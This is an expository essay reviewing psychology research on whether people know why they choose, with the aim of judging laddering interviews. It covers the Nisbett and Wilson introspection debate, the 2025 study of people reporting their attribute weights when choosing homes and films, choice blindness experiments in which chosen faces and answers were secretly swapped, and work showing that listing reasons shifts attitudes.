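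Calderon, Mac Giolla, Ask and colleagues reported the replication project's results in April 2026, in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*. They tested 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions. The effects below are differences between group averages, measured in standard deviations, and a positive number supports the theory.

| Type of distance | Original study | Replication (95% confidence interval) |
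|---|---|---|
| time | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) |
| space | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) |
| social | – | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) |
| likelihood | – | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) |

Only the effect of time was in the predicted direction and distinguishable from zero, and it was less than a tenth of its original size. Social distance had the opposite of the predicted effect. However, the abstract and concrete answers that people chose between also differed in how positive they sounded, and the social effect disappeared when Calderon and colleagues controlled for this. Defenders of the theory reply that some of the samples included many inattentive people, who would make any real effect look smaller.

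These results do not directly refute Freitas and colleagues, because the experiments listed by CLIMR, the replication project, all test distance, and none gave people a series of why-questions. But the replication weakens the theory that made a lasting "abstract mindset" seem plausible, and it shows how badly small studies in this field could overestimate an effect. Until someone repeats the why-question experiments on a similar scale, it would be unwise to assume that a few such questions change how people think about unrelated matters afterwards.

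The problem for laddering arises if people answer "why?" by naming a purpose, and the purpose of a purpose is usually more general, which is a much safer assumption than a lasting mindset. Someone who buys chips out of habit can still answer repeated why-questions until she reaches self-esteem, so that abstract answer is not evidence that she had an abstract goal in the shop. A confound similar to the one in the replication may also affect ladders. A respondent might prefer "responsibility to family" to "habit" because it is more abstract or because it is more flattering.

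### What an abstract top rung can show

Ladders do contain some information about the people who produce them. In the weight-loss study, students also rated how much losing weight mattered to them. Five of the goals they mentioned accounted for 27% of the variation in these ratings, and four of the links between goals accounted for 38%. Adding links improved the prediction based on goals, but adding goals did not improve the prediction based on links, so how people connect their goals may be more informative than which goals they name. Pieters and colleagues searched many goals and links for the best predictors, using a lenient threshold and only 51 students, so both percentages are probably too high. Even so, the answers are probably not pure invention.

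That is a reason to look at the whole ladder, not just the last answer. When Ruth says she refused the app because she values freedom, her friend learns that she connects the two and is willing to give freedom as a reason. The fact that freedom comes last in the chain does not show that she cares about it more than privacy, or that she wants privacy only for the sake of freedom. To find that out, her friend would also have to ask whether she wants freedom partly for the sake of privacy.

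## How well people know why they chose

Even the first answer in a why-chain is a claim about causes, and it may be wrong. When Ruth says she refused the app because she cares about her privacy, she may be mistaken about why she refused. Psychologists have argued for almost fifty years about how often people make this kind of mistake, and much of the argument goes back to *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In that paper, Nisbett and Wilson claimed that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. On this view, people explain their own choices in much the same way as they would explain a stranger's.

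### The 1977 argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. Experimenters changed something about a situation and found that it affected what people did.
2. When the experimenters asked people to explain what they had done, they rarely mentioned this influence, and they often denied it when someone suggested it.
3. Other people, who had only read a description of the situation, guessed the same reasons.
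4. So people who explain their own behaviour are applying theories, which they share with those around them, about what usually causes such behaviour.

The best-known evidence came by accident from what looked like a consumer survey. Nisbett and Wilson had tried without success to manipulate the smell of some clothes, but noticed that the position of the clothes affected people's choices. In one version, 52 passers-by said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had affected them, usually with a worried glance.

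In another experiment, 81 psychology students memorised a list of word pairs and then did a word-association task with prompts such as "name a detergent". Students who had learned the pair "ocean-moon" were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such pairs, learning the pair doubled the share of students who gave the expected word, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all of the students could still remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned one as a reason for their answer. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, their mother used it, or they liked the box.

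These answers may be more accurate than they seem. If 10% of students say "Tide" without any prompting, about half of those who said it after learning the word pair would have said it anyway, and "my mother uses Tide" could fully explain their answer. For the other half, the mother's detergent and the word pair may have produced the answer together. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that the influences they studied may have been necessary without being sufficient, so people may often have been right that something else mattered more.

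People also reported influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how moving students found the extract, yet 86% of those who read the passage said it increased the impact. This is the more worrying mistake for laddering, because an interviewer who hears a plausible reason has no cause to question it.

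The comparison with outsiders comes from an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied whether the file said she was attractive, had excellent academic results, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and had been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether participants expected to meet her. Participants then rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each factor had affected each rating. Observers who had seen no file guessed how such factors would affect them. The table gives correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

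| Judgement of the applicant | Participants' reports and the real effects | Participants' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants knew what had affected their view of her intelligence but had almost no idea what had affected their other judgments of her. In every case, their explanations closely matched the guesses of observers who had never seen the file. The observers' guesses about intelligence were just as accurate as the participants' explanations, correlating 0.98 with the real effects. Nisbett and Wilson think participants did well on intelligence because their culture has clear rules about what counts as a sign of it.

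A shared theory is a good explanation where participants and observers made the same mistakes, but it is less convincing where both were right, because two people can reach the same answer in different ways. If a friend guesses that I left a party early because I was tired, that doesn't show that I was guessing too. In *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, Adair and Spinner (1981) similarly objected that using the similarity between participants and observers as evidence against people's access to their own cognitive processes confounds the test. They also thought that demand effects could explain Nisbett and Wilson's data.

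### When people should get it right

Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be right about their reasons quite often, though they are often remembered as having shown that people don't know why they do anything. They predicted that people would report the real influence accurately when it is easy to notice and a plausible cause, and when there are few other plausible causes. If a stranger walks up and hits you, for example, you will know why you dislike him. But they thought you would know this by applying a sensible theory rather than by looking inward.

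They also expected reports to be less accurate in some circumstances that are common in laddering. As time passes, people forget what was present when they chose and guess at likely causes instead, so their explanations should become more stereotyped. People also tend to look for large causes of large effects. In one study, insomniacs blamed stress or chronic anxiety for their sleeplessness and overlooked hot bedrooms and irregular hours. Someone who explains why she changed careers may likewise overlook a short commute and talk about independence. This idea is speculative and based on a few interviews, but it would bias why-chains towards grand answers even when the interviewer doesn't want them.

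Nisbett and Wilson did accept that people know what they are paying attention to, what they feel and what they intend, usually better than an observer does. This is a large concession, because many answers to "why?" report intentions. If Ruth thought "they'll track what I buy" as she closed the sign-up page, she can remember that thought. But Nisbett and Wilson say she can only offer a theory about whether it made her close the page.

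### The objections

In 1978, Smith and Miller argued that no evidence could refute Nisbett and Wilson's position as stated, because it treated wrong answers as evidence that people lack access to their own minds and attributed right answers to theories that happened to be good. This isn't entirely fair, since Nisbett and Wilson did propose that people would show real awareness if their reports were more accurate than those of observers. Smith and Miller also found that several of the experiments had used inappropriate statistical tests. When they reanalysed the data about the job applicant, they found clear evidence that participants did have access to their mental processes. They recommended that researchers study when people have such access instead of whether they have it.

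Each correlation in the table compares group averages for only five factors, which is an obvious weakness. Suppose the spilled coffee made half of the participants like the applicant more and the other half like her less. The average effect would be zero, and everyone who correctly reported an effect would seem to be wrong. Each participant also saw only one version of the file, so none of them could compare their reactions to the applicant with and without the spill. Nihm, in *Self-reports on mental processes*, complained that researchers use designs like this and then, when people fail to identify what the experimenter varied, conclude that those people don't understand their own behaviour. Later experiments on choice blindness avoided the problem by secretly replacing what each person had chosen.

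In a broader critique, *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks (2014) reviewed several areas of research and concluded that psychologists had greatly overstated the role of unconscious influences. They blamed poor tests of awareness, a failure to consider other explanations for famous results, and a habit of accepting conclusions that felt right. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agreed that the quality of the evidence depends on the measures of awareness, but thought the review understated how much evidence there was.

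The stockings study is one of the famous results that Newell and Shanks criticise. They say Nisbett and Wilson asked people about the wrong thing by assuming, without justification, that position itself drove the choices. Nisbett and Wilson themselves guessed that shoppers looked at the stockings from left to right and put off choosing the ones they saw early. A shopper who did this might have compared each pair with the previous one and kept the newer one if it seemed at least as good. She would have been judging by quality, as she said, and position would have mattered only because it determined which pair she saw last. Her answer would then be a reasonable description of how she chose, but it still couldn't explain why she ended up with that pair, because the four pairs did not differ in quality.

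*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical defence of introspection, draws a similar distinction. It argues that sceptics have confused a decision process with its psychological causes, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. On this account, the shopper could be well aware of how she decided and know nothing about what influenced her. That may be right about introspection, but it won't reassure an interviewer who asks "why?" to find out about the causes.

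Wilson's view had not softened much by a later review, *Self-Knowledge* (Wilson and Dunn, 2004). Wilson and Dunn describe much of the mind as inaccessible because of how it is built, not because people repress what they would rather not know. They add that introspection cannot reach these parts of the mind however hard people try. If so, a fifth "why?" is no better than the first at finding a reason that operates there. They think some forms of introspection may help people build a useful story about themselves, but suggest that people seeking self-knowledge also watch their own behaviour and consider how others see them.

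### One hundred choices between two homes

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) measured what mattered to individual people, which none of the 1977 experiments had done. Its five studies included 1,144 Americans. Of these, 723 each made enough choices for the researchers to estimate what mattered to them using a computer model, and the other 421 tried to work out how someone else had chosen.

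In two of the studies, participants imagined they were looking for a home to rent and made 100 choices, each between two homes. A table listed nine attributes of each home, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and participants had to wait seven seconds before choosing. A third study used real films, with attributes such as plot and dialogue, and participants had to watch the trailer of one of the films they had chosen. Everyone was told to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report on it afterwards.

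In the simplest model, people give each attribute a weight, multiply it by a home's score on that attribute, and add up the results. Suppose Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, and Home B scores 0.5 and 1.0. Someone who gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20 values Home A at 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.715 and Home B at 0.575, so she prefers A. Someone who gives both attributes a weight of 1 values A at 1.1 and B at 1.5, so she prefers B. Researchers can learn a good deal about a person's weights from a hundred choices, but little from one.

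People also take shortcuts. They may use only one attribute, count several attributes equally, or notice only which home is better on an attribute, not by how much. These shortcuts can be combined, which gives six possible methods in all. Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of people used the full calculation, which earlier research had assumed everyone used. They estimated each person's weights and method from the choices, then asked the person how much each attribute had mattered and whether they had used each shortcut.

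| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used only one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| The same, for each person's three heaviest attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Participants who reported their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

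About half of the participants in the studies of homes used only one attribute, which made their task easy because they just had to name it. But the correlations stayed high without them. People also did fairly well on the three attributes that mattered most to them, so they were doing more than remembering which ones they had ignored.

Participants were worse at describing their method. They clearly did better than random guessing, which would be right about 17% of the time, but more than half of them in each study got at least part of it wrong. Knowing that size mattered a lot seems easier than knowing how one combined it with everything else.

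Morris and colleagues also asked 147 people from the field of decision science to predict the results for homes. Their average guess about the method, 36%, was right. For the weights, they predicted an average correlation of only 0.44, and the highest guess was 0.80, made by three people. Senior faculty were furthest off, at 0.32, perhaps because they had spent the most time with the older literature.

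Accuracy varied widely around these averages. Some people reported their weights and method almost perfectly, and others did worse than chance. Morris and colleagues found no trait that predicted who would do well, and questionnaires about how much insight people think they have into themselves didn't predict it either. An interviewer therefore can't assume that a respondent who seems self-aware is giving more accurate answers.

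### Did they look inward or work it out?

Accurate reports alone do not refute Nisbett and Wilson. They knew of studies in which stockbrokers and clinical psychologists gave partly accurate accounts of how they weighed information, but argued that these professionals might just be repeating rules from their training, and asked for studies that controlled for this.

The 421 observers were a control of this kind. Each saw all the choices one earlier participant had made and tried to report that person's weights and method. The observers earned a bonus for accuracy and the original participants did not, so the comparison favoured the observers. They also had far more information than the observers in 1977, who had read only a summary. Even so, the original participants did better. Their average correlation was higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which puts the observers at about 0.63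 and 0.32. The original participants were also 24% to 35% more likely to identify the whole method correctly.

By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, these people showed some awareness of why they had chosen as they did. The observers' scores show that a careful outsider can infer much of the same information from behaviour alone.

Another explanation is that someone may have known for years that she hates small homes, which would give her an advantage over an observer even if she had no access to how she made her recent decisions. Nisbett and Wilson allowed for such cases but thought they were rare. Morris and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the person they were judging. These are reasonable points, but a person can know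 that she hates small homes without having rented many. A more direct check, suggested by Nisbett and Wilson, would be to ask people for their weights before they make any choices and see whether their later reports are more accurate.

An interviewer may not care which explanation is correct as long as the answer is accurate. But it would matter when people choose out of character, because someone who relies on her general knowledge of herself will then wrongly give her usual reason.

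### Why both sets of findings can be true

The stockings were identical, so people had no good reason to prefer any of them and something trivial could decide the choice. Morris and colleagues instead made the two homes differ substantially on every attribute. They also showed people a list of the attributes, all of which people would expect to care about. Nisbett and Wilson expected accurate reports under almost exactly these conditions.

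The two kinds of study also looked for different influences. Morris and colleagues shuffled the order of the homes and the attributes, and their models included only the attributes. If a participant had a slight tendency to pick the home on the right, the models would have treated it as noise. She could have reported perfectly how much weight she gave to size and every other attribute, and still not have known that position led her to choose one of two nearly equal homes.

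The two papers give incompatible accounts of where accurate reports come from. Nisbett and Wilson held that even correct answers come from theories about behaviour, but the comparison with observers is evidence that some of them don't. Morris and colleagues suggest an experiment that could settle more of this. It would use a subtle visual cue to change how people weigh the attributes, in a way nobody would predict, and test whether they can report the change.

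### From one report to a ladder

Participants in these studies reported how much size had mattered in choices they had just made, which resembles the bottom rung of a ladder. An interviewer would go on to ask why size matters, but the models don't include those reasons. One person may want a large home because she owns a piano, and another because he hopes to impress his parents. If they give size the same weight, the same model fits them both.

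To check a top rung such as freedom in this way, a researcher would need many choices between options that differed in how much freedom they offered but did not always differ in other ways too. The size of a home can be measured in square feet, but people would disagree about how much freedom a supermarket app offers. Even Ruth's own answer might change after her friend's questions.

The timing also differs, because participants described choices from the same session, whereas a question about why someone has always valued independence covers years of decisions, most of which they have forgotten. Morris and colleagues warn that people may be less aware of influences that aren't set out for them in a table, and that in social choices they may prefer not to know or admit what influenced them.

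Participants in the study by Morris and colleagues rated attributes from a list, and it is easier to recognise a reason than to come up with one. The researchers also asked participants to describe in their own words how they had chosen, before showing them the questions about weights and shortcuts. Those descriptions are the study's closest equivalent to interview answers, but the researchers did not analyse them in the paper.

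## Invented reasons: the choice blindness experiments

In the studies of stockings and homes, researchers had to estimate what had influenced people before they could judge the reasons people gave. Choice blindness experiments avoid this problem. The experimenter secretly replaces what a person chose with what they rejected, then asks why they chose it. A reason that fits only the replacement cannot explain the original choice, so researchers can tell it is wrong without knowing the true reason.

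### What counts as confabulation

Confabulation differs from lying because the person believes the explanation, and from guessing because the person takes it for a memory. Suppose Ruth closed a sign-up page because the form was long, but later tells a friend she did it for privacy. If she remembers the real reason but wants to sound principled, she is lying. If she can't remember and says "it was probably privacy", she is guessing. If she infers that it must have been privacy and mistakes this inference for a memory, she is confabulating.

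Suppose privacy really was her reason, but she has forgotten this and works out the right answer by thinking about what sort of person she is. Her answer is a correct rationalisation. If she mistakes it for a memory, it has the same source as a confabulation and would feel the same to her, but her friend gets a true answer. Nisbett and Wilson thought that many correct explanations arise this way. Experiments that look for mistakes can't detect them.

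Doctors see confabulation in patients with conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, point out that these patients' accounts are often so far from reality that anyone can tell they are false. Healthy people's invented reasons would usually be plausible, so researchers need cases where they know a reason can't be right.

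### Swapping the card

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues created such cases in an experiment they published in 2005. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. The experimenter used a double card and sleight of hand three times per participant to hand over the other photograph instead.

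Participants noticed about 13% of the swaps at once, and no more than 26% even counting those they said afterwards they had noticed. The rest of the time, they looked at a face they had rejected moments earlier and explained why they preferred it. One participant who had chosen the dark-haired woman said, "I chose her because I love blondes".

A participant who chose a dark-haired woman can't have done so out of a love of blondes, so that answer shows that people can give a fluent and specific reason for a choice they never made. Many other answers are weaker evidence. "She has nice eyes" could be true of both women, so a participant who says it while looking at the wrong photograph may be giving the real reason for the original choice. Johansson and colleagues think this is a strained reading of their results as a whole, because the reasons often matched the photograph in the participant's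 hand so well.

The effect extends beyond faces to taste. Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion* describes an experiment in which shoppers tasted products from containers with a hidden second compartment, which let the experimenters swap one product for another. Shoppers noticed only a third of the swaps, and only half when the options were as different as sweet cinnamon apple and bitter grapefruit.

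### Comparing real and invented explanations

Johansson and colleagues expected explanations of real and swapped choices to be very different, because people may be able to remember making a real choice but have no memory of making a swapped one. In a new experiment, 80 people each explained six choices between faces, three of them swapped. After removing the swaps that people noticed and unusable recordings, the researchers had 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of swapped ones.

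The researchers compared the explanations on more than 30 measures, including hedges such as "I think", pauses, laughter, emotional words, variety of vocabulary and the pronouns that liars tend to avoid. People did not hesitate or hedge more when explaining a swapped choice than a real one. Only two differences appeared, both in the longer explanations. Nouns made up 8.9% of the words about real choices and 7.8% of the words about swapped ones, and positive adjectives made up 4.7% and 3.7% respectively. With so many measures, chance alone would probably produce one or two such differences, and neither was statistically significant after correcting for the number of measures. The same measures revealed more than twenty differences between men's and women's explanations, so they weren't simply too crude.

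The longer explanations came from a version of the experiment that somewhat resembled a laddering interview. The experimenter nodded, said "yes, yes" and asked questions such as "what else did you think of?" to keep the person talking for up to a minute. This raised the average length from 20 words to 97, but the invented explanations were still almost impossible to tell from the real ones. Follow-up questions therefore may not expose a made-up answer. But the experimenter only asked for more reasons, not why big eyes or a nice smile mattered to the person, so the experiment tested only the first step of a laddering interview.

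In a commentary on the article, James Moore and Patrick Haggard wrote that the similarity implies people may justify real and swapped choices by the same process. That is possible, but similar words can have different sources. A visitor to Paris and someone who has only read a guidebook may describe the Eiffel Tower in the same way. Participants also had a photograph in front of them in both cases, and could describe it whether or not they remembered choosing it. So the experiments leave open whether ordinary reasons are invented. Morris and colleagues' comparison with observers is some evidence that they often aren't.

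### Reversed answers about values

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested choice blindness for moral views, which people might be expected to know better than their taste in strangers' faces. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. About half rated general principles, such as whether society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. The others rated current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

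The questionnaire was on a clipboard, and a lightly glued slip of paper covered some of the statements on the first page. When participants folded that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to the clipboard and exposed the opposite statements underneath. The ratings stayed where they were, so a person who had strongly opposed surveillance now seemed to have strongly supported it. The experimenter asked each participant to read three answers aloud and explain them, and two of the three were reversed. To prevent misunderstandings, the experimenter summed up each answer with a question such as "so you do agree that…?"

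Participants corrected about 47% of the reversals, including a few they mentioned only when the experimenter explained the trick. Of the participants, 69% accepted at least one reversal. Some of these opinions were strong. The average accepted reversal moved the answer by 4.4 points, and even when people had originally chosen 1 or 9, they accepted 31% of the reversals. People who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing the reversals. Politically active people did notice more of the reversals about current issues than of those about general principles.

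Three raters then read the explanations without knowing the original answers. They agreed that 53% of participants had argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once. Doing so may take little invention. Someone who opposes surveillance has probably heard that it can prevent terrorist attacks, and may accept that this counts in its favour. The prevention of attacks was already a justifying reason, and the participant's mistake was to present it as the reason for their own answer. Ruth could probably make a decent case for loyalty apps if a friend convinced her that she had signed up for one.

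Hall and colleagues suggest that people's moral views are more flexible than the ratings imply, and that this may not always be a fault when the issues are complicated. They resist concluding that an opinion is not real if a person will argue against it a minute later, because half of the Swedish population would then have no real opinions on the most prominent moral issues of the day. They also resist calling the ratings meaningless, because the questionnaire was much like those that researchers use all the time.

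Religious views seem to be open to the same manipulation. *I once was blind* (McKay, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies that reversed people's answers to questions such as whether there is life after death and whether religion is a force for good in the world. A substantial share of participants accepted and justified the reversed answers. Their religious attitudes then shifted toward the false answers by more than one standard deviation, a large effect. Believers were as likely as atheists to notice the changes.

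### Whether explaining a false answer makes it stick

People who accept a false answer may adopt it more fully if they also have to defend it. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments that tested this, with 140 and 232 participants. Participants used a tablet to rate political statements on a 100-point scale. One statement, for example, was about whether the state should take over schools from local councils. The experimenter then went through four of the answers with them, two of which the tablet had moved to the opposite side of the scale. Half of the participants only read out each statement and confirmed their answer, while the others also explained their answer. Everyone could change their answers, and participants corrected 48% of the false ones in the first experiment and 50%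 in the second.

Participants rated the same statements again a few minutes later and about a week after that. Their views barely moved on statements where the researchers had not altered their answer, or where they had corrected the alteration. The table shows how far their views moved towards the false answers they had accepted, combining the estimates from both experiments.

| | A few minutes later | About a week later |
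|---|---|---|
| Only confirmed the false answer | 19.6 points | 10.5 points |
| Also explained it | 30.3 points | 20.2 points |

Explaining a false answer was associated with an extra shift of about 10 points (95% interval 3.4 to 16.1). Whether or not they had explained the answer, people moved back towards their original view by about the same number of points over the week. People who talked for longer about a false answer they had accepted did not shift noticeably more, so the number of reasons may matter less than having to give any.

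These comparisons may exaggerate the effect of explaining, because participants who had to explain their answers corrected more of the false ones (53% against 44% in the first experiment, and 56% against 46% in the second). If explaining helped people catch changes to their firmest views, the false answers they still accepted would tend to be about views that were easier to shift. Comparing all the altered answers, including the corrected ones, avoids this problem. Explaining then added only about 3 points, and the difference was not statistically clear in either experiment. However, people's initial confidence in a view did not clearly predict how far it moved, which makes the problem look less serious. The shift itself is well established, but the extra effect of explaining is less certain than it appears in the table.

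### Two readings: choice error and choice change

Researchers and philosophers disagree about what happens when someone accepts a swap. On the choice-error reading, someone who picked the dark-haired woman still prefers her but wrongly believes they picked the blonde woman, and they invent a preference to match. On the choice-change reading, the person comes to prefer the blonde woman when they see her presented as their choice. They give sincere reasons for what they now prefer, and their only mistake is not noticing that their preference changed.

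Later behaviour gives the choice-change reading some support. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) found that participants who chose again from the same pairs of faces became more likely to pick the face that the experimenter had falsely presented as their choice. In the political experiments, more than 40% of the accepted false answers were still on the new side of the scale a week later, compared with 12% and 17% of the answers the researchers had left alone. People who only confirmed a false answer also moved by about 20 points, so they did not have to argue for the new view in order to shift.

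However, a later change of opinion doesn't show that the person had already changed their mind when they gave their reasons. They may have been wrong about their answer and then adjusted their opinion to fit the mistake. Not everyone changes their opinion, either. In *Choice Blindness in Financial Decision Making* (McLaughlin and Somerville, 2013), participants made choices about investments and pensions. When they did not detect a swap, 20% of their responses implied a significant change of preference, but 62% kept to the original preference. Many of these people may have been giving their real reasons without noticing that the option in front of them no longer matched.

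The disagreement matters more for learning what a person values now than for learning why they made the original choice. "I chose her because I love blondes" is a claim about the past, and it is false on both readings. But if the choice has changed, the person may really endorse the reason now, even though it had no part in the original choice.

### How many people really fail to notice

Most of these experiments count a swap as unnoticed if the participant doesn't mention it, but people may notice a swap and say nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi et al., 2025) tested for this with a computer version of the task. Participants explained 16 choices, eight of them swapped, after looking at each picture for five seconds. The researchers then revealed the trick and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all the pairs.

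In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs. They mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time and later identified 83% of the rest, wrongly picking fewer than one unswapped pair each on average. In the second, 23 people chose between black-and-white faces. They mentioned 60% of the swaps at the time, but later identified only 29% of the rest and made about two wrong picks each. The later identification test is weak evidence of whether people had noticed the face swaps they didn't mention, because they also failed to pick out almost half of the ones they had mentioned.

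Ten people in the photograph experiment never mentioned a swap. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them. If their accounts are accurate, these eight knew they hadn't chosen the picture and justified it anyway because the task seemed to require it, so they were not confabulating.

Participants' pupils also widened more after swapped choices than after unswapped ones, even when the participants didn't mention the swap. Grassi and colleagues interpret this as surprise and as evidence that people knew about the swap. An earlier team had found the same reaction and attributed it to mental effort without awareness. Pupil size alone can't show which explanation is right. The memory test is better evidence that people knew, and its results for the photographs are hard to explain otherwise.

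Grassi and colleagues accept that their results may not apply fully to the original experiments. Their participants saw eight swaps, not three, and so had more reason to become suspicious as the session went on. Only 10 of the 41 people in the photograph experiment mentioned the first swap, although 31 later picked it out. A card trick is also more convincing than a computer, because participants who see the wrong face on a card may blame their own memory. Hall and colleagues argue that people who did not mention the reversed moral answers were not hiding anything, because they seemed genuinely surprised when they learned about the trick.

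Whether people speak up also depends on how much they trust the experimenter. In another 2025 paper, *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues interrupted a computer version of the face task with a fake Windows error. An actor playing a researcher then fixed the problem, appearing either competent or incompetent. A third group saw no error. The 77 participants justified their choices by clicking a button such as "Eyes" or "Nose", but could instead click "I chose the other card". On the next swap, 44% of those who had met the incompetent researcher clicked "I chose the other card", compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of those who had seen no error.

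The difference had mostly gone by the last swap. Two more experiments, with 41 and 442 participants, changed people's expectations before the task through a chat in the waiting room or the wording of a welcome message. In both, the groups differed only on the first swap. People who expected incompetence also reported slightly more swaps that had not happened, so they may have become more willing to report a doubt rather than better at noticing swaps. In every group, participants failed to report more than half of the swaps, although a button for reporting them was on the screen each time.

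Some participants in the original experiments therefore probably missed the swap, and others probably noticed something odd but trusted the experimenter more than themselves. The same could happen in a laddering interview. If an interviewer rephrases "a treat after mowing the lawn" as "so it gives you a sense of accomplishment", the respondent may agree and explain why accomplishment matters. That agreement is weak evidence that they meant accomplishment.

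## How giving reasons changes attitudes and values

Asking people why they hold an attitude can change it, even without the deception about their own answers that the choice blindness experimenters used. Timothy Wilson, who wrote the 1977 paper with Nisbett, later asked people why they liked or disliked many different things, and found that how much they liked them often changed afterwards.

In the experimental task, called reasons analysis, people list why they feel as they do about something before they rate or choose it. A comparison group rates or chooses without listing reasons. In this research, an attitude is how favourably a person views something, such as a jam, a boyfriend or a political party.

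### How a reason can replace a reaction

Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), illustrate the process with a Monet painting of a haystack. Spelled out in steps, it goes like this:

1. A woman sees the painting and likes it, but doesn't know exactly why.
2. When she thinks about why, she recalls whatever comes to mind easily, is easy to put into words and sounds plausible. Here, she thinks that some of the colours aren't very pleasing and that a haystack is rather boring.
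3. She takes these thoughts to be the reasons for her feeling, although they may have had little to do with it.
4. The thoughts are negative, so she concludes that she doesn't like the painting much.
5. Over the next few weeks the thoughts fade, she goes back to judging paintings as she usually does, and she likes the Monet again.

Wilson and colleagues describe this as a temporary change in the weights people give to different attributes. Suppose a woman normally gives a poster's mood a weight of 0.8 and its humour a weight of 0.2. A Monet that scores 0.9 for mood and 0.1 for humour is worth 0.74 to her, and a cat poster that scores 0.3 and 0.9 is worth 0.42. Jokes are easier to explain than moods, so after listing her reasons she might use weights of 0.3 and 0.7. The Monet is now worth 0.34 and the cat poster 0.72, so she chooses the cat poster. When her usual weights return, the cat poster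 is again worth 0.42 to her, less than the Monet at 0.74.

Giving reasons doesn't always change an attitude. People are good at finding reasons for what they already want, and then their attitude stays the same. Wilson and colleagues expect a change only when the thoughts that come to mind conflict with the person's first reaction. Such a conflict is more likely when people know little about the subject. It is unlikely for something like a can opener, because there are few plausible reasons for liking one, and those are probably the real ones.

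If someone loves a painting for its mood but says she loves it for its nice colours, her attitude won't change, because the reason she gave is wrong but still favourable. An interviewer who uses laddering therefore can't infer from a steady attitude that the respondent's reasons were correct.

### Jams and posters

In the best-known experiment, Wilson and Schooler (1991, *Thinking too much*) compared 49 students' preferences for strawberry jams with the judgements of trained experts. Newell and Shanks retell the study in The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. The students tasted five jams that the experimenters had picked to cover a range of quality. Half then wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the other half wrote about why they had chosen their university major. Everyone then rated the jams.

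The correlation between the students' ranking and the experts' was 0.55 for those who wrote about their major and only 0.11 for those who wrote about the jams. For comparison, someone who matched the experts' ranking except for swapping their first and third jams would have a correlation of 0.60. If she swapped only the first and fourth, it would be 0.10.

In a second study, 243 students chose among university courses, and the experts were students who had already evaluated those courses. Analysing reasons again reduced agreement with the experts. Rating every attribute of every course also reduced agreement, but apparently in a different way, by making the courses seem more alike.

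Wilson and colleagues saw a problem with this standard, since someone who prefers a different jam from the experts hasn't clearly made a mistake. They therefore designed the 1993 study so that people would judge their own choices.

In one study, 43 female students looked at five posters: a Van Gogh, a Monet and three humorous ones. About half of the women had half a page per poster to explain why they liked or disliked it, and the others wrote about their studies and career plans. Each woman then rated the posters from 1 to 9 and chose one to take home, which she hadn't been told to expect.

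| Poster | Average rating, no reasons | Average rating, after reasons | Chose it, no reasons | Chose it, after reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 6.62 | 5.50 | 33% | 23% |
| Monet | 7.48 | 6.59 | 62% | 41% |
| cartoon of animals in a balloon | 3.88 | 6.17 | 0% | 9% |
| cat, "Gimme a Break" | 4.00 | 5.39 | 0% | 18% |
| cat, "One Step at a Time" | 3.76 | 4.83 | 5% | 9% |

The Monet remained the favourite in both groups, and 14 of the 22 women who analysed their reasons still took home an art poster, compared with 20 of 21 in the other group. The reasons they gave fit the proposed mechanism. On average, the women listed about twice as many reasons for liking each humorous poster as for disliking it (1.95 against 0.92), but their reasons about the art were more evenly balanced (1.59 against 1.20). Women who hadn't analysed their reasons greatly preferred the art, so the listed reasons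 probably don't describe what normally makes such students like a poster.

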